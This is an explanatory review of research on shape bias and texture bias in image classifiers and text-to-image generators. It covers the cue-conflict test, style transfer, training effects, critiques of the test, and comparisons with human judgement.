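# Shape bias and texture bias in generative image models, and their agreement with human judgement

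## Shape, texture and two ways of classifying an image

Shape bias is the tendency to name an object by its form rather than by the pattern on its surface. Texture bias is the opposite tendency. The term "shape bias" comes from research on how children learn nouns. Machine vision researchers adopted it to compare artificial classifiers with people, and have since applied it to text-to-image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions.

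If the fur in a photograph of a cat is replaced with the wrinkled skin of an elephant but the outline is kept, people still see a cat. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, ran such an image through ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%. The next two labels were the indri, a kind of lemur, at 26.4% and the black swan at 9.6%. The same network correctly labelled the original photograph as a tabby cat (71.1%) and a plain patch of elephant skin as an Indian elephant (81.4%).

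Text-to-image generators give the human answer far more often. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) had three of them classify pictures of this kind. Of the answers that named either the shape or the texture, 92% to 99% named the shape, the same range as among individual human observers. Researchers still disagree about the cause and about how far this result shows that the models see as humans do.

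### What counts as shape and what as texture

Geirhos and colleagues use "shape" for the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. These include the silhouette, which is the object's outer boundary in the image, and the lines inside it, such as the edge of an ear against the head. Shape is therefore both global (the outline and the arrangement of the parts) and local (the form of each part). A texture is an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. For example, two patches cut from a photograph of elephant hide contain different wrinkles, but the density, direction and contrast of the wrinkles are about the same in both.

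Spatial frequency, another way to describe an image, measures how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a dark body against a light wall, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as single hairs and crisp edges. Blurring removes the high frequencies, so engineers call it low-pass filtering. High-pass filtering removes the low frequencies and leaves something like a faint line drawing.

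Shape corresponds only roughly to low frequencies, and texture to high ones. A blurred cat keeps its outline and loses its fur, but a sharp outline needs high frequencies, and the broad stripes of a zebra are a fairly low-frequency texture. The mismatch showed up when Geirhos and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 to classify mostly by shape. The retrained network handled almost every distortion they tried better than the ordinary version did, but it handled blur worse. They suspect that it relied on sharp edges.

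Shape and texture are also hard to separate. A photograph of many bottles side by side meets the definition of a texture, even though each bottle is an object, and Geirhos and colleagues used such photographs as their bottle texture. The wrinkles in elephant skin are small contours. Changing an object's surface can also damage its shape in the wider sense. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) point out that filling a silhouette with a piece of another photograph can erase the features inside the outline and bring in recognisable features of the other object. In the cat-and-elephant picture, the skin pattern covers the background as well as the cat. Any test of shape against texture uses one particular rendering of each, and the score depends partly on those renderings.

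### From children's nouns to neural networks

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed a small U-shaped wooden object to two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults, and called it a "dax". Both the word and the object were new to the participants, who therefore had no earlier associations with them. The experimenters then held out pairs of other objects, which differed from the dax in size, texture (cloth or sponge) or shape, and asked which of the two was also a dax. Both children and adults tended to extend the word to objects of the same shape. In *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012) describe this experiment and repeat it with a Border Collie called Gable. After ten minutes with the new object and its name, Gable extended the name to objects of the same size. After 39 days he tended to extend it to objects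 of the same texture. So a learner can attach names to objects quite well without a bias towards shape.

The children's task is visually easy. The objects have simple forms and the right choice matches the dax's shape exactly, so a child need not analyse the form into parts. According to *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning*, the child does need to know that an object's name most likely depends on its shape rather than its colour, size or texture.

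*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied the test to neural networks. It used sets of three photographs: a probe, an object of the same shape in a different colour, and an object of the same colour in a different shape. In one set, the probe was a silver tuning fork, the shape match was a black tuning fork, and the colour match was a silver guitar capo. The network was Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers compared the numbers that the network computes for each photograph just before its final answer, and gave the probe the label of the match whose numbers were closer to its own.

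The network chose the shape match in 68% of the trials with 50 sets of laboratory stimuli, and in 97% with 30 sets collected from the web. A network with no preference would choose it in 50%. The researchers also trained fifteen copies of the network that differed only in their random starting values. All fifteen reached nearly the same accuracy, but their shape preference on the laboratory stimuli varied, with a mean of 63% and a standard deviation of five points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore a poor guide to which cue a network uses.

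This result is compatible with the elephant result that followed a year later, because Ritter and colleagues tested shape against colour and did not test texture. A network can favour texture over shape and still favour shape over colour. The percentages also measure different things. Ritter and colleagues counted every trial, since the procedure allowed only two answers. The figures for image generators come from cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object class with the texture of another. A classifier may give such an image a third label, so shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that name either the shape class or the texture class. A model with a shape bias below 50% counts as texture-biased.

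### Discriminative and generative classification

A discriminative classifier goes straight from the image to the label. With x for the image and y for the label, it estimates p(y | x), the probability of the label given the image. A generative classifier starts from a model of how the images of each class look, p(x | y), and picks the label under which the image in question is most probable. Bayes' rule connects the two:

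p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

The prior, p(y), is how common the class is, regardless of the image. The overall probability of the image, p(x), is the same for every label, so it drops out when comparing labels. Jaini and colleagues assume that all classes are equally common, so the prior also drops out and only p(x | y) matters.

A simplified example with two classes shows how a generative model could classify the cat with elephant skin. Suppose a picture has only two features, outline and surface, and that these are independent within each class. The model has learned that 90% of cat pictures have a cat's outline and 1% have a surface like elephant skin. Of elephant pictures, 2% have an outline like a cat's and 90% have elephant skin. The probability of a cat's outline with elephant skin is then 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the cat class and 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for the elephant class. With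 equal priors, the probability of "elephant" is 0.018 / (0.009 + 0.018), or two thirds.

So a generative classifier can be texture-biased. The outcome depends on whether a cat with the wrong skin or an elephant with the wrong outline is less improbable under the model. Suppose the training pictures include many drawings and statues of cats, and the share of cats with a skin-like surface rises from 1% to 4%. The cat's figure becomes 0.036 against the elephant's 0.018, so "cat" gets two thirds of the probability. An unequal prior can have the same effect. If cats are four times as common as elephants, the original numbers give 0.8 × 0.009 = 0.0072 for the cat and 0.2 × 0.018 = 0.0036 for the elephant, and "cat" again gets two thirds.

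A discriminative classifier learns such probabilities directly from labelled examples and does not have to represent what a cat looks like. If skin texture alone separates the elephants from the cats in the training set, the network can ignore the outline and still classify those images correctly. A generative model has to account for the whole image, including the outline. This is an intuitive reason to expect generative models to use shape more, but it is limited because both approaches would give the same label if they had the true probabilities. Any difference must therefore come from imperfect learning, and the training data provide little information to either model about an image such as a cat with elephant skin.

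The contrast also matters to the study of human vision. Hermann von Helmholtz argued more than 150 years ago that the brain may have to infer the likely causes of its sensory input, which requires a generative model of the world. Jaini and colleagues summarise the usual view as a trade-off in which discriminative inference is fast but prone to shortcuts, while generative inference is slow but perhaps more robust. For a long time nobody could test this on realistic photographs, because only discriminative models could recognise them. Text-to-image generators made the test possible but introduced a new problem, which is the starting point of *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026). The generators and classifiers being compared usually differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in training objective.

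| Model | What it is | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | A convolutional network of 50 layers, which slides small filters across the image; usually trained on ImageNet | Discriminative |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | Networks that cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other; ViT-22B has 22 billion parameters | Discriminative |
| CLIP | An image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with captions | Discriminative; picks the class description that best fits the image |
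| Imagen | A diffusion model, that is, a generator trained to remove noise from images; it works on the pixels themselves | Generative |
| Stable Diffusion | A diffusion model that works on a compressed code of the image | Generative |
| Parti | An autoregressive model, which predicts an image piece by piece, each piece given the earlier ones | Generative |

The three generators date from 2022 and were not designed as classifiers. Jaini and colleagues used them zero-shot, meaning without training on labelled examples of the task. They replaced each class label with a short text such as "A bad photo of a cat". Parti directly computes the probability of the image given that text, while the two diffusion models only allow an estimate, based on how well they remove noise from the image when given each text.

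### Preference, errors and accuracy

Shape bias measures which cue a model prefers, but not whether it fails on the same images as people do or stays accurate when images change. Error consistency is the degree to which two observers are right and wrong on the same images, corrected for the agreement expected by chance (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). It can be low even when both observers are right 90% of the time, because they may miss entirely different images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on images unlike those the model was trained on. Jaini and colleagues took both measures from the model-vs-human benchmark, which has 17 sets of altered images (sketches, silhouettes, blurred and noisy photographs and others) and laboratory data from 90 people.

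Shape bias, OOD accuracy and error consistency with people do not rise and fall together. When Jaini and colleagues gave CLIP a single text per class, its shape bias was 80% and its OOD accuracy 0.55. With 80 differently worded texts per class, its shape bias fell to 57% and its accuracy rose to 0.71, while its error consistency barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.28. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21%, an accuracy of 0.56 and an error consistency of 0.21. A version that received noisy images in both training and testing had a higher shape bias, 78%, but a lower accuracy, 0.43, and a lower error consistency, 0.18.

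## The cue-conflict test and what it found in discriminative classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues began with a simpler experiment. They took 160 photographs of objects and removed the texture, either by filling the outline with black or by keeping only the edges. Networks trained on ImageNet recognised far fewer of these pictures than people did. The networks may depend on texture, or they may do badly on any picture that looks so little like a photograph. The researchers therefore used cue-conflict images, which look more natural and contain both shape and texture. If a network can recognise both cues, the class it predicts indicates which one it relies on more.

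### Making the images

The 160 photographs show single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. Another 48 pictures, three per category, supply the textures. These are typically patches of skin or fur for animals, and groups of the same object for many manufactured things. Geirhos and colleagues tested four convolutional networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and replaced every source picture that any of the four misclassified. If a network cannot recognise elephant skin on its own, its failure to label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant is not evidence of a shape bias.

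The cue-conflict test merges an object photograph with a texture picture by style transfer, a technique that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* to render photographs in the manner of famous paintings. The technique uses a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. In each layer of the network, each filter i gives a response F_ik at every position k in the image. The procedure starts from an image of random noise and changes its pixels in small steps until the image matches the photograph in layout and the texture picture in statistics.

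To take over the shape, the new image has to produce nearly the same responses as the object photograph at the same positions. If P_ik stands for the photograph's responses, the mismatch in a layer, summed over all filters and positions, is

content loss = ½ × Σ (F_ik − P_ik)²

Gatys and colleagues computed this in a higher layer, where the responses capture objects and their arrangement but not exact pixel values.

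For the texture, the procedure ignores positions. It compares Gram matrices, which hold one number for each pair of filters i and j, summed over all positions k:

G_ij = Σ F_ik × F_jk

The number is high if the two filters tend to respond strongly in the same places. Suppose one filter responds to creases and the other to grey, and the image has only four positions. If both filters respond with (1, 0, 1, 0), the sum is 2, because the creases are grey. If the grey filter responds with (0, 1, 0, 1) instead, the sum is 0. If the grey creases move, so that both filters respond with (0, 1, 1, 0), the sum is still 2. A Gram matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where, so it describes texture but not layout. The style loss is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of the new image and those of the texture picture, taken over several layers to include both fine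 and coarse patterns.

The procedure then minimises a weighted sum of the two:

total loss = α × content loss + β × style loss

Gatys and colleagues point out that usually no image meets both demands perfectly. The ratio of α to β therefore determines how clearly each source appears. The relative strength of shape and texture in a cue-conflict image depends partly on how the image was made, which critics of the test have emphasized.

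Combining 160 shapes with 48 textures gives 7,680 possible images. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, because a participant can get through that many in one 47-minute session. In 80 of these images, the two categories are the same, for example a bicycle with a bicycle texture. These 80 don't count towards the score because they contain no conflict, which leaves 1,200.

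### From 1,000 labels to one score

The 16 categories comprise five animals (dog, cat, bear, bird and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). They come from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), an earlier comparison of people with networks. People usually say "dog" rather than "German shepherd" when naming an object, but ImageNet has separate labels for the breeds. The researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, to assign ImageNet labels to the broader categories. A network's probability for "dog" is the sum of its probabilities for all the dog labels, and its answer is the category with the highest sum.

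Many of the 1,000 labels belong to none of the categories, so their probabilities are ignored. For the cat with elephant skin, the 63.9% for "Indian elephant" counts towards "elephant", but the 26.4% for "indri" is ignored. Summing also favours categories that contain many labels. If a network gave 0.3% to each of 100 dog breeds and 20% to a single elephant label, its answer would be "dog", with 30%, even though the elephant label had the highest individual probability.

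The score itself is simple:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network names the shape category for 200 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 600 and some other category for the remaining 400. Its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 600) = 25%, which leaves out the 400 other answers. A network with 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 1,120 others would also have a shape bias of 25%, although it hardly recognised anything.

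The discarded share is large. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports shape and texture answers separately. The answers from its standard ResNet-50 matched the shape for 11.7% of the images and the texture for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. For the other 39.9%, they matched neither.

### The human experiment

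Ten people with a mean age of 23 viewed the cue-conflict images in a dark cabin, with their heads on a chin rest. Each trial began with a small square in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, followed by the image. The paper's main text gives the image's exposure as 300 milliseconds, but the appendix gives 200, which fits the stated trial length of 2,200 milliseconds. Random noise then replaced the image for 200 milliseconds. Such a mask limits feedback processing in the visual system, and Geirhos and colleagues used it to make the comparison fairer to networks that pass information in one direction only. A four-by-four grid of category icons then appeared for 1.5 seconds, and the participant clicked on one.

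Before the experiment, participants practised on 320 ordinary photographs and heard a beep when they answered incorrectly. The experimenters gave neutral instructions for the cue-conflict images. They asked participants to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure, and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Jaini and colleagues give the range for individual observers as 92% to 99%. The four networks mostly chose the texture, with a shape bias of 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Much deeper, wider and more compact networks gave similar results. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, did too, so the texture bias is not peculiar to ImageNet. A substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both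 people and networks, and the 95.9% excludes answers in which people named neither cue.

Two further groups of ten saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to ignore the textures answered almost exactly like the neutral group, which suggests that people go by shape unless told otherwise. Those told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category took longer (a median of 942 milliseconds against 828) and still showed a substantial shape bias. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed this last group's data and found that participants chose the right texture only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

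In an earlier part of the study, people recognised almost all of the 48 texture pictures when they saw them on their own, but in the merged images they could barely identify the textures even when they tried. Their 96% score therefore reflects some inability to make out the texture as well as a preference for shape. The difference from the networks is still real, because the networks were given the same images and identified the texture quite often.

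The result also depends somewhat on how the two cues are combined. As a check, Geirhos and colleagues cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures and showed them to 32 other people. These participants again went mostly by shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than with style transfer. The researchers consider these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less distinct in them.

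### Changing what the network sees in training

ImageNet may not require a network to learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues point to BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of the image, with no information about how the patches fit together. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet's five most probable labels included the correct ImageNet label for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for a full ResNet-50.

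To remove this shortcut, they made Stylized-ImageNet. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434, and kept the original label. One lemur might have the brushwork of a landscape and another that of a portrait, so texture no longer helps to identify the animal. The 9 × 9 BagNet fell to 10.0% on these images, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%.

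The retrained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. Since its architecture was unchanged, convolutional networks can evidently classify by shape. The size of the increase is less informative, because Stylized-ImageNet trains a network to ignore textures produced by style transfer, and the test also uses textures produced by style transfer. Using a different, faster algorithm for the training images reduced this overlap but did not remove it.

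After the new training, the network's top label was correct for only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, down from 76.1%. Training on both collections together raised this to 74.6%, and a further round on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the original network's accuracy.

Hermann and colleagues asked whether a shape bias requires such unnatural training images. They first tested whether shape is inherently harder for these networks to learn by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, once to classify the shape and once to classify the texture. The clearest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because the large and small letters are equally identifiable in principle. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and less time to do so. They concluded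 that the texture bias comes mainly from training on ImageNet, and then varied that training.

One cause of texture bias was random cropping, a standard technique in which the network is trained on a randomly chosen part of each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area and enlarged to full size. Cropping often destroys the object's outline but leaves much of its texture. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and that of AlexNet from 28.2% to 37.5%. The copy of AlexNet that Geirhos and colleagues tested had scored 42.9%. Shape bias is therefore a property of a particular trained network, and a gap of a few points between two architectures means little unless they were trained the same way.

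They then added colour distortion, blur and noise, which resemble the variation people encounter in daily life, and applied each to a random half of the training images. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The column for answers that name neither cue can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
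|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 40.5% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations to 75% of images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 39.6% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
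| + training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network classifies more often by shape than by texture, though it was trained on no stylised pictures. Its score of 62.2% closes somewhat more than half of the gap between the standard network and the human average. The share of answers that name neither cue hardly changed from the first row to the last, so shape answers replaced texture answers.

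The score can also rise because a network gets worse at recognising textures, with little improvement on shapes. Hermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a photograph had been rotated, and then trained only its last layer to name objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained to name objects from the start. Its shape answers were only slightly more frequent (14.2% compared with 13.5%), but its texture answers were much less frequent (29.8% compared with 48.2%).

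The same experiments included an early test of a generative training objective. BigBiGAN learns both to produce images from a code and to translate images back into that code. A classifier built on the image-to-code part had a shape bias of 31.9%, ten points above the ordinary network but still clearly texture-biased. It is not a generative classifier, however, because it uses only BigBiGAN's learned features and maps them to labels in the usual discriminative way. SimCLR, which learns to match differently altered versions of the same photograph, reached 37.0%. An ordinary supervised network trained with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably accounted for SimCLR's advantage.

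Changes to the architecture had small effects. A ResNet-50 with its convolutions replaced by a form of attention, in which the network weighs nearby positions by their content, scored 20.2%, while the comparison network scored 23.2%. CORnet-S, modelled on the primate visual system, scored 20.3%.

Shape bias describes what a network's answers depend on, and the network may have detected much more. Even a network with a low shape bias can have information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the shape category from AlexNet's internal responses to the cue-conflict images. Using the last convolutional layer, it was right 77.9% of the time, and a similar classifier for texture was right 65.6% of the time. Yet AlexNet's own answers mostly followed the texture. Shape became harder to recover in its final layers, which turn the features into a label.

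Whether more shape-biased models are more or less accurate appears to depend on what else differs between them. The table might suggest that shape bias lowers accuracy, but when Hermann and colleagues compared 16 successful architectures with identical training settings, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found both trends in a newer set of models. Among ResNet-50 models that were trained differently, the more texture-biased ones were more accurate, and among different architectures with the same training, the more shape-biased ones were.

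### Larger models and recent scores

The highest shape bias for a discriminative model rose sharply in 2023. Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained ViT-22B on about four billion images with semi-automatic labels from a list of 30,000, then trained it further on ImageNet. The version for 384 × 384 pixel images had a shape bias of 87%, which they described as the highest recorded until then. They put most earlier models at 20% to 30%.

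ViT-22B, a discriminative model, comes within ten points of the human average without training on any stylised images, but this does not establish that its size was the reason. Jaini and colleagues list a much smaller vision transformer, ViT-L, at 42%, but it was also trained on a different, smaller set of images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the data.

There is also direct evidence against a simple rule that bigger models use more shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compares several relatives of CLIP. A version with eight billion parameters was more accurate than one with about five billion, but had a significantly lower shape bias. CLIP models built on a ResNet had a much lower shape bias than any built on a vision transformer. Architecture may therefore matter more than the experiments of Hermann and colleagues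 indicated, because they replaced convolution with attention inside a ResNet and did not test full vision transformers.

Kim and colleagues measured a texture bias of 77% for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images, which corresponds to a shape bias of 23%. This agrees with the original 2018 measurement for that network, but they dispute that the number reflects how the network really uses texture.

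Results for newer large models are mixed. Kim and colleagues trained only a final layer on ImageNet labels, on top of fixed pretrained networks. They tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and three of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions. On the cue-conflict images, two of the OpenCLIP models had no statistically reliable preference for shape or texture, while the third and all three DINOv2 models preferred shape. Texture bias is thus typical of convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training, but can no longer be safely assumed in discriminative classifiers in general. ResNet-50 is therefore a weak comparison for text-to-image generators, which learned from far more varied pictures.

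## Objections to the cue-conflict test and other ways to measure cue use

Critics of the cue-conflict test have questioned its images, its human experiment and its scoring. Most of their evidence comes from discriminative classifiers, but it also matters for image generators, whose high shape bias was measured with the same images and formula.

### Mixed cues

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that style transfer carries over colour and pieces of outline from the texture picture, when it should take only the texture. One of their examples has the shape of a boat and the texture of chairs. A network that labels it "chair" may have recognised parts of chairs rather than a surface pattern.

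Kim and colleagues tested how well style transfer separates shape from texture. For each class, they compared how often ImageNet-trained models recognise the shape in cue-conflict images with how often the models recognise silhouettes and edge drawings. If a class's edge drawings were easy to recognise, its shapes in the cue-conflict images tended to be too, but silhouettes showed no clear relation. Style transfer therefore seems to preserve local contours better than overall form. Recognition of the textures also correlated somewhat with recognition of the pure shapes, which suggests that some shape leaks into the texture. This is fairly weak evidence, since some classes may be easier to recognise than others in any kind of picture.

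The objection is partly about how texture and shape are defined. Geirhos and colleagues counted many bottles side by side as a texture, so by their definition a network that recognises the small bottles is using texture. The same network is using shape by the definition of Burgert and colleagues, who count the form of an object's parts as local shape.

The procedure also doesn't ensure that the two cues are equally strong. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard with elephant texture in which the keyboard is unrecognisable, and a bear with clock texture in which the bear is not visible. Answering by texture for such images hardly shows a preference for texture over shape, because the shape can't be recognised.

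### Texture in the background

In a cue-conflict image, the texture covers the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this imbalance produces much of the texture bias. They first trained small networks on artificial images that each contained two simple features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. When the researchers combined features from different classes, the networks tended to classify the images by whichever feature covered more pixels, whether a shape, a texture or a colour. Swapping the pixel counts of the large and small features reversed the preference.

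They then altered the original cue-conflict images and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them without retraining it. The table gives its scores. The shares of shape and texture answers can be calculated from the shape bias and the share of images for which the network's answer matched either cue.

| Version of the images | Shape bias | Named either cue | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
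| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Landscape as background | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

With a white background, the same network goes from texture-biased to shape-biased. When Wolff and Wolff gradually faded the original background back in, the texture bias rose almost linearly. A white background removes texture, but it also makes the outline stand out more. The landscape version lacks that clean contrast, and the network still followed shape slightly more often than texture.

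Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background in six steps and tested more kinds of model. They used sets of three images, as Ritter and colleagues had, but with a texture match in place of the colour match. Every model's shape bias rose as the background faded. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 went from 2% to slightly above 50%, while the vision transformers, including CLIP, reached 70% to 80%. An untrained ResNet-50 also scored high. In this experiment, the shape was in exactly the same position in both matching images, so overlapping pixels may have raised the scores. The preference for shape remained when the researchers moved the objects to random positions, and the original classification procedure gave a similar pattern for the supervised models.

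These results undermine the claim that ImageNet-trained networks prefer texture in general. But the networks still differ from people, who saw the same textured backgrounds and chose by shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the networks may have trouble separating the object from its background, which would be a real difference from human vision, though not a preference for texture.

### The icons in the human experiment

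Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert et al. and Tartaglini et al. both point out that this may have pushed people towards shape. Someone who saw both a cat and elephant skin, and had no instruction about which to report, might have picked the cat icon because it looked more like the picture.

The icons probably don't account for the whole human score, since even participants told to choose the texture category rarely did so. But those participants used the same icons, and matching a patch of skin to a silhouette may be harder than matching an outline to one. Repeating the experiment with written category names would show how much the icons affected the score. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their human experiment, but with different images.

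This objection affects only the human reference value. If the true human figure were, say, 85% instead of 96%, the image generators would be more shape-biased than people.

### The ratio and the restricted labels

Kim and colleagues point out that shape bias is a ratio, so a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same 80% score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score can even rise while a model gets worse at recognising shapes. In Wolff and Wolff's experiment, shrinking the object from 50% to 25% of its original size raised the shape bias from 87.7% to 89.1% but lowered the share of shape answers from about 50% to 38%.

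Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they gradually reduced the precision of the numbers stored inside ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, while shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose. On their own test, the networks became worse at recognizing both shapes and textures.

They also object to restricting the answers to 16 categories. If a network's most probable label for a cat-shaped image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test ignores "rabbit" and counts a correct shape answer.

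Restricting the labels to 16 categories raises the measured shape bias considerably. With all ImageNet labels available, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Computed from these averages, shape bias is 16% with all labels and 40% with restricted labels. There is still a good reason for the restriction. The human participants also had 16 options, so giving a network 1,000 would make its task different from theirs.

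### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

Several of these objections stem from the complaint that researchers have used one number to measure three different things. *Preference*, which the cue-conflict test measures, is which cue a model follows when the two disagree. *Reliance* is how much accuracy a model loses on ordinary images when one cue is removed or weakened. *Sensitivity* is how often a model recognises a cue at all.

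A network's sensitivity to shape, its reliance on shape and its shape bias can differ completely. For example, a network might recognise 90% of animals from their outline alone and 90% from their fur or skin alone. It would be highly sensitive to both cues but rely heavily on neither, since either is enough. If it always gave the texture answer when the cues conflicted, its shape bias would be 0%.

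### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues set out to measure reliance. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and weakened one kind of information at a time:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the object's parts.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely keeps strong edges.
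- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to shades of grey.

Twenty people and a range of networks classified the resulting images. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and could answer "not clear". The table shows the accuracy retained, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
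|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with weakened texture but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. A modern training procedure more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 retained when local shape was disrupted, so this reliance is not inherent to the architecture either. CLIP came closest to people in both shape conditions and with weakened texture.

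The conclusion depends on how much each transformation removes. In the study's own measurements on ImageNet photographs, a bilateral filter of nearly the same strength left about half of the texture (0.52 on a scale where the original is 1), while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape (0.18). A network may lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

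Shuffling may also interfere with texture. A 6 × 6 grid divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into pieces about 37 pixels wide. If a network looks for patterns in windows 33 pixels wide, very few of those windows would fit inside a single piece. Burgert and colleagues' texture measures remained at 1.00 after shuffling, but they track local contrast and fine detail, and would not detect whether a recognisable patch of fur had been cut in two. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial block edges and that no transformation isolates a cue perfectly.

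Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare transformations of equal strength. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements, independent of the networks under test, and calculate how well these separate the categories:

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

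The damage done by a transformation is then 1 − J(altered) / J(original). If J falls from 4 to 1, the damage is 0.75. The researchers used Gaussian blur to weaken texture. They disrupted shape with grid distortion instead of shuffling, because grid distortion bends the image smoothly and leaves no seams.

At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues. But Jiang and colleagues changed the transformations as well as the method of comparison, and blur is a poor way to remove texture alone. Burgert and colleagues found that Gaussian blur removed more texture than the bilateral filter did, but also more shape, so a network that relied on crisp outlines would lose accuracy from blur too. Jiang and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the transformations, models and images they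 tested.

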